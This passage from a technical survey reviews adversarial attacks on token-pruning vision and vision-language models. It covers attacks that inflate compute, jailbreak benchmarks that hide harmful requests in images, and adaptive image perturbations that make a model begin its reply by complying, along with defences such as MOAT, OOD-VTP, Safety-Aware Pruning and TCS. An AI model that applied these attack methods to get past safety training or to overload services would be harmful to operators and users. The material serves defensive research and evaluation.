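The attack loss for ATS is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the token scores and equal scores. For A-ViT it is the squared running total of the halting scores, and for AdaViT it is the squared distance of each keep-or-drop decision from "keep". The classification loss penalises changes in the model's output. Without it, accuracy fell substantially. Including it changed the compute by only about 1%, so an attacker can preserve the model's output while barely weakening the attack on compute.

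The table shows the cost of DeiT-S in GFLOPs. Without pruning, the cost is 4.6.

| Change to the image | ATS | AdaViT | A-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.09 | 2.25 | 3.57 |
| Random noise | 3.10 | 2.26 | 3.56 |
| Ordinary attack on the answer | 3.07 | 2.49 | 3.64 |
| DeSparsify, one perturbation for all images | 3.31 | 2.71 | 3.85 |
| DeSparsify, one per class | 3.40 | 2.94 | 4.07 |
| DeSparsify, one per image | 4.20 | 3.27 | 4.60 |

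With one perturbation per image, accuracy dropped by about a point at most. The single perturbation for all images cost between 4 and 7 points. (The clean accuracies in this test go up to 92.8%, well above what DeiT-S achieves on ImageNet, so they probably measure agreement with the unpruned model.)

Random noise and an ordinary adversarial attack hardly changed the compute, so these methods are unlikely to use much more compute by accident. Attacks designed to increase compute had the largest effect on images that initially needed the least. With ATS, images that averaged 2.7 GFLOPs needed 4.2 after the attack, while those that averaged 3.3 needed 3.9.

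The attacker needs to know which method the model uses. Perturbations computed against ATS or A-ViT worked to some extent on AdaViT, but other combinations mostly failed. Optimising against all three methods at once largely overcame this, raising compute to 3.83, 3.16 and 4.52 GFLOPs. Transfer between models followed a similar pattern. A perturbation computed on one of three classifiers and used on another had an average effect of only 9% to 14%, apparently measured as a share of the compute saved. Optimising against all three classifiers raised the effect to between 44% and 59%.

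### How much of the saving an attack removes

The survey by Goyal and colleagues compares the attacks with a measure called Attack Success, the share of the compute savings that an attack takes away:

AS = (F_attack − F_min) / (F_max − F_min) × 100%

F_min is the cost of the pruned model on clean images, F_attack its cost under attack, and F_max the cost without pruning. For DeSparsify against ATS, this gives

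(4.20 − 3.10) / (4.60 − 3.10) = 73%

*DeSparsify* uses the same measure without naming it. Its attack on ATS raised floating-point operations from 3.09 to 4.20 GFLOPs, an increase of 36%. The abstract and introduction together make the effect seem much larger, because the introduction describes a 74% increase in operations. The 74% is the share of the savings that the attack removed.

The choice of measure even reverses the order of the three methods, as the survey's figures show.

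| Method | AS, SlowFormer | AS, DeSparsify | Rise in operations, SlowFormer | Rise in operations, DeSparsify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ViT | 100% | 100% | 24% | 24% |
| ATS | 60.0% | 73.3% | 29% | 35% |
| AdaViT | 40.4% | 43.4% | 42% | 45% |

A-ViT looks the most vulnerable by Attack Success because the attacks eliminate all of its compute savings, but those savings were small. AdaViT saves the most compute, so its compute use has the most room to increase. Even under attack, it uses less compute than A-ViT does on clean images (3.27 GFLOPs against 3.70). The increase in operations is more useful for planning capacity, while Attack Success is more useful for judging whether pruning is still worthwhile.

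The survey also appears to combine results from two different DeSparsify tests. The accuracy losses it lists, 0.1 points for A-ViT, 1.2 for ATS and 0.2 for AdaViT, match the original paper's test at 32/255, while the GFLOPs beside them match the test at 16/255. Accuracy losses were small in both tests, so the mismatch doesn't change the conclusion.

Yehezkel and colleagues attribute A-ViT's weakness to its reliance on one entry per token and suggest that methods that use more parameters to make the pruning decision are more robust. They also call attention scores, which are not trained for pruning, "even less vulnerable". Goyal and colleagues reverse this claim in their summary of the passage, saying that such scores can be more brittle. The results don't clearly support either version, since ATS, which uses attention scores, lost less of its savings than A-ViT but more than AdaViT.

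AdaViT appears resistant because the attack could not switch on blocks 4, 10 and 12, which used no tokens even on clean images. In the other nine blocks, the attack made AdaViT keep as many tokens as it could. The share of active tokens rose from 0.53 to 0.75, the maximum with nine of twelve blocks active, and stayed there when Yehezkel and colleagues doubled the perturbation limit. The attack had apparently removed all the savings that depended on the input. The remaining savings came from blocks that AdaViT skips for every image, so they are as safe as savings from a fixed budget.

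### Counted operations and measured cost

All the figures so far count operations, and those for AdaViT and A-ViT are partly hypothetical. The code that Yehezkel and colleagues tested for these two methods sets discarded tokens to zero but doesn't remove them, so the processor still computes on them. The researchers calculated by hand how many operations removing them would save. Memory, energy and running time stayed almost the same under attack, because pruning had not reduced them in the first place.

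ATS does remove its tokens, so they could measure it on a graphics processor.

| DeiT-S | GFLOPs | Energy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 4.6 | 3,020 mJ | 10.9 ms |
| ATS, clean images | 3.09 | 2,663 mJ | 12.8 ms |
| ATS, attacked images | 4.20 | 4,595 mJ | 13.8 ms |

The attack added 36% to the operations but only 8% to the running time. Even before the attack, the model in this set-up ran slower with ATS than without pruning. Yehezkel and colleagues attribute this to overhead from the sampling step.

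Fayyaz and colleagues had measured a speed-up on a different processor, from 1,010 to 1,403 images per second. This 39% gain is smaller than the 59% expected from the cut in operations. Sampling overhead probably matters less when the processor handles many images together.

The 72% rise in energy looks alarming, since it takes the pruned model well above the cost of no pruning at all. I would not put much weight on it. Yehezkel and colleagues repeated the measurement at other perturbation limits, and energy did not follow the number of operations:

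| Perturbation limit | GFLOPs under attack | Rise in energy | Rise in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 3.90 | 13% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 4.20 | 72% | 8% |
| 32/255 | 4.42 | 25% | 10% |

The strongest attack used far less energy than the middle one, for no obvious reason. On a smaller version of the same classifier, random noise raised the measured energy by 53% but the number of operations by only about 7%. The timings are much more orderly and seem more reliable.

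Computing a perturbation for one image took about 15 seconds with ATS and added one millisecond to the victim's processing time. The victim would have to process that image some 15,000 times before its extra computing time matched the attacker's. Per-image perturbations are therefore a poor way to overload a data centre, though they could still harm a device with a small battery or a strict deadline. A patch or universal perturbation requires less computation per image because the attacker can reuse it on many images.

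Batching might increase the attack's effect. When ATS processes a batch of images, it cuts them all to the length of the image with the most surviving tokens. For a batch of 512 ordinary images, Fayyaz and colleagues found that the longest had 129 of the original 197 tokens at stage 7. A single attacked image that kept nearly all its tokens would raise the length for the other 511 too. Much of the extra computation is avoidable, because the fully connected layers, which account for most of the total, can process only the tokens that each image kept. Yehezkel and colleagues report the time per input, so their measurements don't show how much batching would add.

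### Edits to text

Text classifiers can also drop tokens adaptively. Transkimmer, for example, uses a small network in each layer to select which tokens go on to the next. *No-Skim* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; first released December 2023) attacked Transkimmer in the language models BERT and RoBERTa.

No-Skim changes one word at a time, up to five times. Each time, it finds the word that most affects how many tokens survive, generates a set of replacements, and tries them all to see which makes the model keep the most tokens. A replacement is either another word or the same word with a random character inserted, like a typo.

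An attacker with full access to the model can use gradients to find the influential word. One who sees only the share of surviving tokens can delete each word in turn and watch how the share changes. An attacker who sees neither can use the model's response time divided by the text's length as a proxy for the share, because running time rises with the number of tokens kept. The timing attack did about as well as the one that sees the share directly. On film reviews with BERT, the two attacks raised the share from 45.8% to 61.7% and 61.0%.

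The results below are for attacks that make five character edits with full access to the model. The task in SST-2 is to decide whether a film review is positive, and the task in MRPC is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing.

| Model and task | Tokens kept, before | Tokens kept, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 45.8% | 67.4% | 90.4% | 75.3% |
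| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 34.3% | 44.1% | 93.1% | 86.0% |
| BERT, MRPC | 55.7% | 74.3% | 85.3% | 38.7% |
| RoBERTa, MRPC | 51.4% | 75.4% | 83.6% | 63.2% |

According to the abstract, compute increased by "over 145% on average", but the table's largest increase in the share of tokens kept is 47%. The researchers may have meant that compute rose to about 145% of its original level. The share of tokens kept isn't a complete measure of compute, since a misspelled word can split into more tokens than the original, but these extra tokens are unlikely to explain the gap.

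No-Skim is also much easier to notice than DeSparsify. Its objective has no term to preserve the model's answer, and BERT's accuracy on MRPC fell below 50%. SST-2 reviews average 25 words, so changing five words can alter a fifth of the text. The mildest version, which changed characters in reviews given to RoBERTa and relied only on timing measurements, lowered accuracy by 2.4 points and raised the share of tokens kept from 34.3% to 41.4%.

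### Token limits and randomised transformations

The obvious defense is to partly restore a fixed limit on tokens. Yehezkel and colleagues limited each block to the average number of tokens it had used on a separate set of images. When an image exceeded the limit, the model dropped the lowest-scoring tokens. Under attack, the limit reduced ATS's compute from 4.20 to 3.17 GFLOPs, close to the 3.09 it used on clean images, and AdaViT's from 3.27 to 2.36. A-ViT still used 3.95 GFLOPs, compared with 3.57 on clean images. None of the three lost accuracy on clean images, which is a little surprising because a limit set at the average should remove tokens from the complicated images that an adaptive token count is meant to help.

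Navaneet and colleagues retrained the model on images with adversarial patches drawn from a growing pool. According to the survey, this extra training cut Attack Success on A-ViT from 100% to 34%.

Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *MOAT*, leave the model alone and alter the image before it goes in. MOAT works in three steps:

1. It resizes the image by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, then crops or pads it back to its original size, so that the perturbation no longer lines up with the patches.
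2. It replaces each pixel with the median of the 3 by 3 square around it, which removes isolated spikes.
3. It compresses the image as a JPEG at quality 75, which discards fine detail.

They tested it on 500 ImageNet images against DeSparsify with a limit of 8/255, using only ATS.

| | DeiT-S, compute saved | DeiT-S, accuracy | DeiT-Tiny, compute saved | DeiT-Tiny, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
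| Clean images | 31.4% | 83.5% | 34.8% | 79.0% |
| Attacked images | 12.4% | 65.1% | 16.9% | 55.4% |
| Attacked images with MOAT | 28.2% | 73.7% | 31.4% | 64.8% |
| Clean images with MOAT | 30.5% | 76.5% | 34.1% | 67.4% |

MOAT recovered most of the lost savings. Attack Success for DeiT-S fell from 60.6% to a reported 7.5% with the defence, although the paper's GFLOPs (3.12 clean, 3.26 attacked and defended, 4.54 unpruned) imply about 10%. By either figure, combining the three transformations worked better than using any one alone, which left Attack Success between 15.4% and 32.1%.

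The defense lowers accuracy on clean images by 7.0 points for DeiT-S and 11.6 for DeiT-Tiny, and this affects every user whether or not anyone attacks. A gentler setting kept DeiT-S at 79.1% accuracy but allowed an Attack Success of 12.1%. Goyal and colleagues put the overhead at a negligible 0.007 GFLOPs, but that again counts operations. They don't report how much time it takes to resize, filter and compress an image.

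MOAT has not been tested against an adaptive attack. The attacker in the test knew everything about the model and its pruning but computed the perturbation without MOAT's transformations. Goyal and colleagues argue that the random resizing and the rounding in JPEG compression would make an informed attack slower and more difficult. They mention that the standard way to get around the randomness is to average the gradient over many random draws, but they didn't try it. The recovered savings have therefore been shown only against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

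ATS already has a protection that loses less accuracy and doesn't depend on what the attacker knows: its limit, K, on the number of tokens kept. With K set to 48, Fayyaz and colleagues got 75% accuracy from DeiT-S at 2 GFLOPs, about five points below the unpruned model. The images and training differ from those in the MOAT test, so the accuracies aren't strictly comparable. But with this setting the model keeps at most 48 tokens for any image, attacked or not. Yehezkel and colleagues ran their attack on ATS with K set to 197, which is too high to limit the number of tokens.

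## Whether pruning removes attacks or strengthens them

An attacker who doesn't know that a model prunes its tokens may compute a perturbation for the model without pruning. Pruning changes what the language model receives, so the perturbation may stop working. Some researchers therefore propose pruning as a defence. Others have found that models comply with harmful requests more often when they prune tokens.

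### Conventional attacks on a pruned model

As a baseline for CAA, their attack on token rankings, Zhang and colleagues computed conventional attacks on each unpruned model and tested the same images with and without pruning. Pruning with FastV raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on the attacked MME questions from 20.5% to 32.7%. On POPE, pruning lowered LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy under attack from 28.7% to 22.9%.

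The pruned model did better in nine of the 18 combinations with FastV or SparseVLM, worse in eight and the same in one. Average accuracy under attack was 25.6% without pruning and 27.4% with it.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that compression "frequently attenuated" these attacks. They rely on the compression sensitivity gap, which is negative when the pruned model keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy under attack than the unpruned model does. Their gaps for FastV average −22.4%, but eight of the nine don't match the accuracies in the same rows. Recalculating the gaps from those accuracies gives an average of −5.6%. Pruning did weaken some attacks, but the average benefit was small, and the pruned Qwen2.5-VL still got two thirds of the MME questions wrong.

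### Pruning the tokens that the text ignores

The strongest claim for protection comes from Gu, Cui and colleagues in *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*. They start from the observation that image and text tokens are never perfectly aligned. A badly aligned image token may act as an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything in the language model's training, and so disrupt its safety training. Their method, OOD-VTP, removes the image tokens furthest from the text. The distance of image token j is

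D(j) = min over i of [ −a(i, j) ] = −max over i of a(i, j)

where a(i, j) is the attention from text token i, averaged over heads, and i runs over the last half of the text tokens. Despite its name, this distance is an attention score with the sign reversed. A token is far from the text if none of the later text tokens pays it much attention. OOD-VTP is therefore a close relative of FastV, which uses only the last text token.

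Gu and colleagues also compared the pruned and kept tokens without using attention. At layers 13, 15 and 17 of Qwen2.5-VL, the pruned tokens were less similar to the average text token than the kept ones were. This fits the idea of misalignment, but tokens from a patch of blank wall might well be less similar too.

They chose which layer to prune at and what share of tokens to remove by trying all 28 layers and three shares on 30% of each benchmark, then tested on the remaining 70%. For Qwen2.5-VL, the best layer was 13 on SafeBench, 11 on MM-SafetyBench, 2 on HADES and 18 on HallusionBench. The method can prune at several layers, but the settings listed for the main experiments use one layer per benchmark.

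### More refusals, but not only with OOD-VTP

SafeBench, HADES and MM-SafetyBench test jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to comply with requests it has been trained to refuse. All three put harmful material in the image. SafeBench, for example, shows a forbidden request as writing on a white background. Gu and colleagues had GPT-5 mini judge each reply and counted only refusals as successes. A reply that misread the request counted as a failure. These are the refusal rates for Qwen2.5-VL:

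| Method | SafeBench | HADES | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 20.3% | 60.8% | 38.9% |
| FastV | 3.5% | 72.6% | 43.3% |
| PyramidDrop | 7.5% | 67.6% | 42.4% |
| OOD-VTP | 34.0% | 72.3% | 44.0% |

OOD-VTP raised the average from 40.0% to 50.1%, and from 26.1% to 32.8% on a second model, LLaVA-OneVision. Gu and colleagues describe the older methods' effect on Qwen2.5-VL as negligible or harmful. That is true of the averages, but they combine a sharp drop on SafeBench with gains on HADES and MM-SafetyBench. On those two benchmarks, FastV did about as well as OOD-VTP.

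Even on SafeBench, most of the difference between FastV and OOD-VTP comes from the layer at which they prune. FastV prunes at layer 2. When Gu and colleagues moved it to the layers that suited OOD-VTP, between 13 and 17, its refusal rate (this time measured by keywords) rose from 0% to 29.5%, compared with 32.5% for OOD-VTP.

Pruning might also work by deleting the forbidden writing from the image. In two examples, most of the tokens over the writing survived when OOD-VTP removed a quarter of the image tokens, and the model complied. When it removed three quarters, far fewer of those tokens survived and the model refused. But in one of these refusals the model named the forbidden subject, so it had evidently read the writing. One untested possibility is that by layer 13 the text tokens have already absorbed enough of the writing for the model to recognise the request, which would explain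 why the same pruning fails at layer 2.

### Hallucinations and utility

The evidence on hallucination is weaker. Gu and colleagues used CHAIR, which checks image captions for objects that aren't in the picture. With OOD-VTP, the share of Qwen2.5-VL's captions containing at least one such object fell from 23.4% to 15.4%. But CHAIR doesn't penalise omissions, so a model can improve its score by mentioning fewer objects. VTW, which drops all image tokens after a certain layer, lowered the share further, to 14.6%, but it also reduced accuracy on HallusionBench, a set of questions about misleading images, from 59.7% to 43.5%. OOD-VTP raised Qwen2.5-VL's HallusionBench accuracy to 60.5%, a gain of about five questions, while LLaVA-OneVision's fell by almost a point.

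The cost appears mainly in reading. The table shows the trade-off on Qwen2.5-VL, with refusals measured by keywords.

| Image tokens removed | SafeBench refusals | OCRBench (reading, out of 1,000) | MMStar (general questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% | 861 | 55.8 |
| 25% | 25.5% | 855 | 54.0 |
| 50% | 29.3% | 827 | 54.3 |
| 75% | 31.5% | 753 | 52.2 |

Removing half the tokens gives most of the gain in refusals with less than a third of the loss in reading. Pruning this late also saves less compute. Removing three quarters of the tokens cut FLOPs by 35% and made generation 24% faster.

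OOD-VTP is a weak safety measure on its own. The refusal rate on SafeBench was 72.0% with AdaShield, a defence that adds a protective prompt, and 93.8% with AdaShield and OOD-VTP together.

### OOD-VTP under attack

Gu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL against CAGE, the encoder attack that concentrates damage on tokens likely to survive pruning. CAGE cut accuracy on GQA from 60.3% to 39.2% without pruning and from 60.5% to 39.7% with OOD-VTP, so OOD-VTP offered practically no protection against wrong answers. Under CAGE, the model with OOD-VTP still refused more often on SafeBench than the unpruned model (29.8% compared with 16.4%), but CAGE isn't designed to make a model comply with requests.

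Two tests used jailbreak images computed on other models. In one, pruning raised the refusal rate from 90–93% to 97–99%. The scores fit a test of 104 requests, so pruning changed the outcome for between four and nine of them, and most of the attacks had failed to transfer even without pruning. The other test used FORCE, an attack designed to transfer between models. OOD-VTP lowered its success rate from 11.0% to zero on one set of requests and from 2.7% to zero on another. FastV did the same, so the result is little evidence that OOD-VTP's particular choice of tokens helps. A perturbation that barely works on a new model may fail after almost any change to that model.

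The adaptive test is more convincing. The harmful request was in the text, and the attacker altered the image for up to 1,500 steps to make the model begin its reply by agreeing. One version of the attack took the full pruning rule into account. The table gives the attack success rate at each limit on pixel changes.

| | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 58% | 62% | 66% | 66% |
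| OOD-VTP, attack ignores pruning | 4% | 8% | 10% | 14% |
| OOD-VTP, attack uses the pruning rule | 12% | 18% | 18% | 32% |

Attackers who knew the pruning rule at least doubled their success rate in nearly every case (in one, it rose only from 10% to 18%), but they still succeeded far less often than without pruning. That gap is too large to be chance, although the test may have used as few as 50 requests, since all the percentages are even.

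I still hesitate to call this a worst case. The attack optimises the opening of the reply, and top-k selection gives almost no gradient, so the objective doesn't directly push adversarial patches into the retained set. CAA's ranking loss was designed to do that, but nobody has tried it against OOD-VTP. The test also lacks a comparison with random pruning, which might disrupt the perturbation nearly as well.

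### Pruned models that comply more often

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) present the opposing evidence in *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs*. They tested eight compression methods and random pruning on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using MM-SafetyBench, JailBreakV and FigStep, the method behind SafeBench's images. The table shows average attack success over these three benchmarks, and utility as the average of four ordinary benchmarks.

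| Method | Tokens removed | Attack success | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 0% | 54.0% | 64.5 |
| Random | 75% | 52.7% | 63.0 |
| HiPrune (image attention) | 75% | 59.8% | 63.3 |
| PruMerge (image attention) | 75% | 61.9% | 61.1 |
| FasterVLM (image attention) | 75% | 63.2% | 64.3 |
| TRIM (text) | 75% | 62.3% | 63.8 |
| SparseVLM (text) | 75% | 62.7% | 61.8 |
| FitPrune (text) | 75% | 63.1% | 64.3 |
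| LLaVA-MQT (learned queries) | 99.3% | 46.8% | 57.5 |
| LLaVA-Mini (learned queries) | 99.8% | 32.0% | 64.6 |

All six methods that select tokens by importance raised attack success, by 6 to 9 points. The scores are consistent with roughly 1,280 test prompts, so differences of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. Text-guided pruning, which Wang and colleagues single out as the most harmful kind, was on average only about one point worse than image-based pruning, and FasterVLM had the worst result.

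LLaVA-MQT and LLaVA-Mini use learned queries to condense the whole image into a few tokens. Wang and colleagues treat the low success of attacks on these models as evidence that compression can improve safety. But both models have trained components that plain LLaVA-1.5 lacks, and the training may have changed how readily they refuse.

### The attention-sharpening explanation

Wang and colleagues argue that background tokens act as a buffer. Pruning removes them, and the softmax passes their attention to the remaining foreground tokens, some of which carry the harmful content. Let S be the sum of exp(q · k) over the harmful image tokens and N the same sum over the harmless ones. The harmful share of the image attention is

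ρ = S / (S + N)

If pruning removes only harmless tokens, N falls and ρ rises. Random pruning shrinks S and N by about the same factor, so ρ should hardly change. This fits the results on MM-SafetyBench, where attacks succeeded 59.4% of the time against the unpruned model and between 55.6% and 60.1% of the time when random pruning removed 50% to 80% of the tokens.

The increase in ρ depends on how much attention the dropped tokens held. If harmful tokens hold 40% of the image attention and the dropped tokens hold 20%, ρ rises from 0.40 to 0.50. Wang and colleagues let N go to zero, which raises ρ to 1, but attention-based pruning removes the tokens with the least attention, so the increase should be smaller. It could be larger if the pruning scores come from the image encoder and text tokens in the language model attend to quite different patches.

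To test the explanation, they changed how sharply attention was concentrated without changing which tokens TRIM kept. They divided the attention scores of the image tokens by a temperature τ before the softmax, so a higher τ spreads attention more evenly. They measured the spread by entropy,

H = −Σ α(i) log α(i)

where α(i) is token i's share of the image attention. As τ fell from 1.9 to its normal value of 1.0, entropy fell from 2.8 to 2.3, and attack success on MM-SafetyBench rose from 58% to 65%. With natural logarithms, that is like going from attention spread evenly over 16 tokens to attention on 10.

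This is the best evidence for the explanation, because the same tokens were retained throughout. But Wang and colleagues call ScienceQA accuracy relatively stable, although it ranged from 60% to 69%, more widely than attack success did. TRIM normally scores 69.5% on ScienceQA, so spreading out attention presumably made the model worse at using pictures in general, including harmful ones. Sharpening the attention of an unpruned model would be a cleaner test.

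The other evidence is weaker. Across the six importance-based methods, entropy and attack success correlate only moderately (−0.45 by my calculation), and FasterVLM has the highest attack success but the second-highest entropy. In a separate experiment, removing the foreground lowered attack success on MM-SafetyBench to 50.0%, while removing the background raised it to 65.87%, with a ScienceQA score of 69.46. Both background-removal numbers are identical to TRIM's in the main results, so they may come from the same run and not be independent evidence.

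### Safety-Aware Pruning

The remedy, Safety-Aware Pruning (SAP), works on top of an existing pruning method in three steps:

1. It gives each kept image token a risk score, the average attention from the text multiplied by (1 − cosine similarity to a "safe" vector). The safe vector comes from running the model on a short safety instruction. The ten highest-scoring tokens become the suspects.
2. It replaces the least important 10% of the kept tokens with randomly chosen discarded ones, which leaves the total unchanged.
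3. In every layer and head, it moves 60% of the suspects' attention to the restored tokens.

Wang and colleagues tested SAP with five pruning methods. It lowered average attack success from 60–63% to 45–50%, below the unpruned model's 54.0%, and changed utility by at most about 2%. With TRIM, adding SAP raised processing time from 55.9 to 57.2 milliseconds, while the unpruned model took 94.3 milliseconds.

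If the missing background causes the harm, restoring tokens in step 2 should directly reduce it. But step 2 alone lowered the attack success rate with TRIM on MM-SafetyBench only from 65.9% to 63.9%. Step 3, which moves attention away from the suspect tokens, lowered it to 53.6% without restoring any tokens, and the two steps together lowered it to 52.8%. SAP may restore too few tokens to rebuild the buffer. It may also be a general defence against harmful images that has little to do with pruning, and applying step 3 to the unpruned model would help test this.

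The abstract's "up to 62%" reduction is in percentage points and comes from a version of SAP that also suppresses suspect words in the text. This version cut the attack success rate against FasterVLM on MM-SafetyBench from 72.0% to 10.3%, while ordinary SAP cut it to 54.6%. Wang and colleagues report only safety scores for this version, so its effect on ordinary questions is unknown. They also didn't run an adaptive attack. They argue that the variety of pruning methods would make one resource-intensive, but this doesn't protect an operator if the attacker knows which method they use.

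### What could explain the conflict

| | Gu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues (CAA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens kept | those with the most attention from any later text token | depends on the method, mostly by image attention or text relevance | those with the most attention from the text |
| Models | Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-OneVision | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA, LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2.5-VL |
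| Aim of the attack | compliance with harmful requests, mostly | compliance with harmful requests | wrong answers |
| Outcome measured | refusals, mostly | unsafe replies | accuracy with and without pruning |
| Attacker's knowledge of pruning | none in most tests, full in one | none | full in the white-box attack |

The conflict with CAA is the easier one to explain. CAA is designed to make the model lose evidence, while a jailbreak works only if the model understands a request and complies with it. The same pruned model could refuse more often and still answer ordinary questions wrongly. It also matters whether an attack accounts for pruning, since pruning weakened some attacks that did not, while CAA exploited it.

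The two jailbreak studies are harder to reconcile. Li and colleagues, who cite both, say that the effect depends on how compression selects and keeps visual evidence. But OOD-VTP discards the image tokens that receive little attention from the text, much as text-guided pruning does. Wang and colleagues' reasoning implies that OOD-VTP should remove the harmless buffer and make the model less safe, while Gu and colleagues' reasoning implies that FitPrune and SparseVLM should have removed misaligned tokens and made the model safer.

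The studies' different measures don't explain their conflicting results either. A pruned model that can no longer process the request gives a reply that is neither a refusal nor harmful. That reply would count as safe under Wang and colleagues' measure and as a failure under Gu and colleagues'. This should make pruning look better in Wang and colleagues' study, but it looked worse there.

Depth is a better candidate explanation, because moving FastV to later layers changed its SafeBench result so much. It can't be the whole explanation, since OOD-VTP worked best at layer 2 on HADES and between layers 3 and 5 on all three jailbreak benchmarks for LLaVA-OneVision. Tuning probably also matters. Gu and colleagues picked the safest of 84 settings for each benchmark, while Wang and colleagues tested methods designed to preserve accuracy. With OOD-VTP fixed at layer 14, keyword refusals on MM-SafetyBench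 rose only from 33.7% to 35.6%.

Pruning may also affect LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL differently. No experiment has run OOD-VTP on LLaVA-1.5 or SAP on Qwen2.5-VL with the same prompts and judge. Until someone does, it isn't safe to claim that pruning generally makes models either more or less vulnerable to jailbreaks.

Pruning can also be designed to improve safety. *SafePTR* (2025) prunes the image and text tokens furthest from a safety instruction in a few early-to-middle layers, then restores harmless features later. It scores tokens for harmful content directly, whereas the other methods use attention to infer which tokens are expendable.

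### Dropping tokens by position

An older defence used token dropping to obtain a robustness guarantee, but only for image classifiers facing adversarial patches, which are small areas where the attacker can change the pixels to anything. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) builds on derandomized smoothing. The model classifies many copies of an image, each with only a small region visible, such as a vertical band, and the final label is the one predicted for the most copies. Dropping the fully hidden tokens reduces the compute needed for each copy.

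A patch can affect only the copies in which some of it is visible. If it touches Δ of them, it can at worst take Δ votes from the leading label and give them to the runner-up. The label is therefore certain to stay the same if

votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up > 2Δ

For a 224-pixel-wide image with a 19-pixel band starting at every column, a patch 32 pixels wide touches 50 bands, so the leading class must win by more than 100 of the 224 votes. The guarantee holds because the band's position decides which tokens the model drops. An importance score would let the patch influence that decision.

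Five months later, *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer* (2022) still judged such defences too inaccurate for practical use and proposed a new way of training them. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) named derandomized smoothing and pixel masking as the two main state-of-the-art approaches. It said the smoothed transformers achieved better certified accuracy with less computation. The guarantee doesn't cover CAGE, CIRA or FATA, which can change pixels anywhere in the image. T-CAA's border wouldn't qualify as a small patch either, because its top and bottom edges cross every vertical band.

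## Tests of defences

Researchers have no guarantee to rely on, so they have judged defences against CAA, FATA, CAGE and CIRA by experiment. Stopping an existing attack is fairly weak evidence that a defence works, because an attacker who learns of the defence can redesign the attack to get around it. Li and colleagues tested a defence of their own against an attack redesigned in this way, called an adaptive attack, which is a harder test.

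### Averaging the ranking over shifted copies

Translation-Consensus Selection (TCS), by Li and colleagues, relies on important patches still ranking high when the image moves slightly. A patch that an attacker has promoted should be less stable, because the altered pixels have to line up with the grid of patches. TCS works in four steps:

1. It makes three shifted copies of the image, moved by 7 pixels horizontally, vertically, and in both directions. Patches in LLaVA-1.5 are 14 pixels wide, so each shift is half a patch.
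2. The image encoder scores the tokens of all four views, and TCS interpolates the scores of the shifted views back onto the original grid.
3. It converts each token's rank in each view into a rank quantile, which is 1 for the top token and 0 for the bottom one.
4. It averages the four quantiles and keeps the K tokens with the highest averages.

If r(i, v) is the rank of token i in view v and N is the number of tokens, the rank quantile is

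q(i, v) = 1 − (r(i, v) − 1) / (N − 1)

Suppose an attack lifts one of 576 tokens to first place in the original view, but the token ranks 400th in the other three. Its quantile is 1 in the original view and 0.31 in each of the others, so its average is 0.48. A token that ranks 60th in every view averages 0.90 and therefore ranks higher overall. Using ranks also prevents a view with unusually large scores from dominating the average.

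With VisionZip on LLaVA-1.5, TCS cut CIRA's compression-specific failure rate (CSFR) from 18.22% to 3.39%, averaged over POPE, TextVQA and MME and four token budgets. CIRA without its rank inversion had about the same rate (3.7%), so TCS seems to have removed nearly all the harm from reordering the tokens.

The tokens that CIRA promoted were unstable. With a budget of 32, 88% of them ranked in the top 32 in only one view. But only 20% of the tokens that VisionZip would keep for the clean image ranked in the top 32 in all four views, so a half-patch shift also disturbs the ranking for a clean image.

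Interpolating across half a patch averages the scores of two or four neighbouring patches. Part of the benefit may therefore come from smoothing out isolated high scores rather than from comparing views. Smoothing the scores of the original view alone, without shifted copies, would be a useful comparison.

On clean images, TCS barely changed the pruned model's average accuracy over the three benchmarks and four budgets, which went from 68.1% to 67.9%. Accuracy fell by about a point at 192 tokens and rose by about a point at 32. Under CIRA, TCS raised accuracy from 57.4% to 67.5%, almost the clean level.

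### What the extra views cost

TCS needs three more passes through the image encoder. One pass through CLIP's 24 layers takes about 191 billion operations by the FLOPs formula from the FastV paper. By the same formula, and not counting the text, LLaVA-1.5's language model needs 2,986 billion for 576 image tokens and 323 billion for 64.

| Tokens kept | Encoder and language model | With TCS | Saving without TCS | Saving with TCS |
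|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 (no pruning) | 3,177 billion | – | – | – |
| 192 | 1,167 billion | 1,739 billion | 63% | 45% |
| 64 | 514 billion | 1,086 billion | 84% | 66% |

TCS more than doubles the computation for the model with 64 tokens, but pruning still saves two thirds of the operations. Li and colleagues process the four views as one batch, so running time may increase less than the number of operations, though they report no timings.

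The tests of TCS covered only LLaVA-1.5 with VisionZip, which takes its scores from the encoder. For a method such as FastV, the shifted copies would also have to pass through the first layers of the language model, so the defence would require more computation.

### An attack that expects the shifts

The shifts in TCS are fixed and public. Li and colleagues' adaptive attack computes CIRA's objectives on all four views at every step and averages them to produce a single altered image. The limit on pixel changes stays at 4/255 and the attack still takes 100 steps, but each step needs four times as much encoder computation.

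The table gives the average CSFR over the three benchmarks.

| Tokens kept | CIRA, no defence | CIRA, TCS | Adaptive CIRA, no defence | Adaptive CIRA, TCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 8.8% | 2.6% | 6.3% | 6.6% |
| 128 | 14.2% | 2.7% | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| 64 | 23.0% | 4.0% | 21.6% | 13.2% |
| 32 | 26.9% | 4.4% | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Average | 18.2% | 3.4% | 17.0% | 12.7% |

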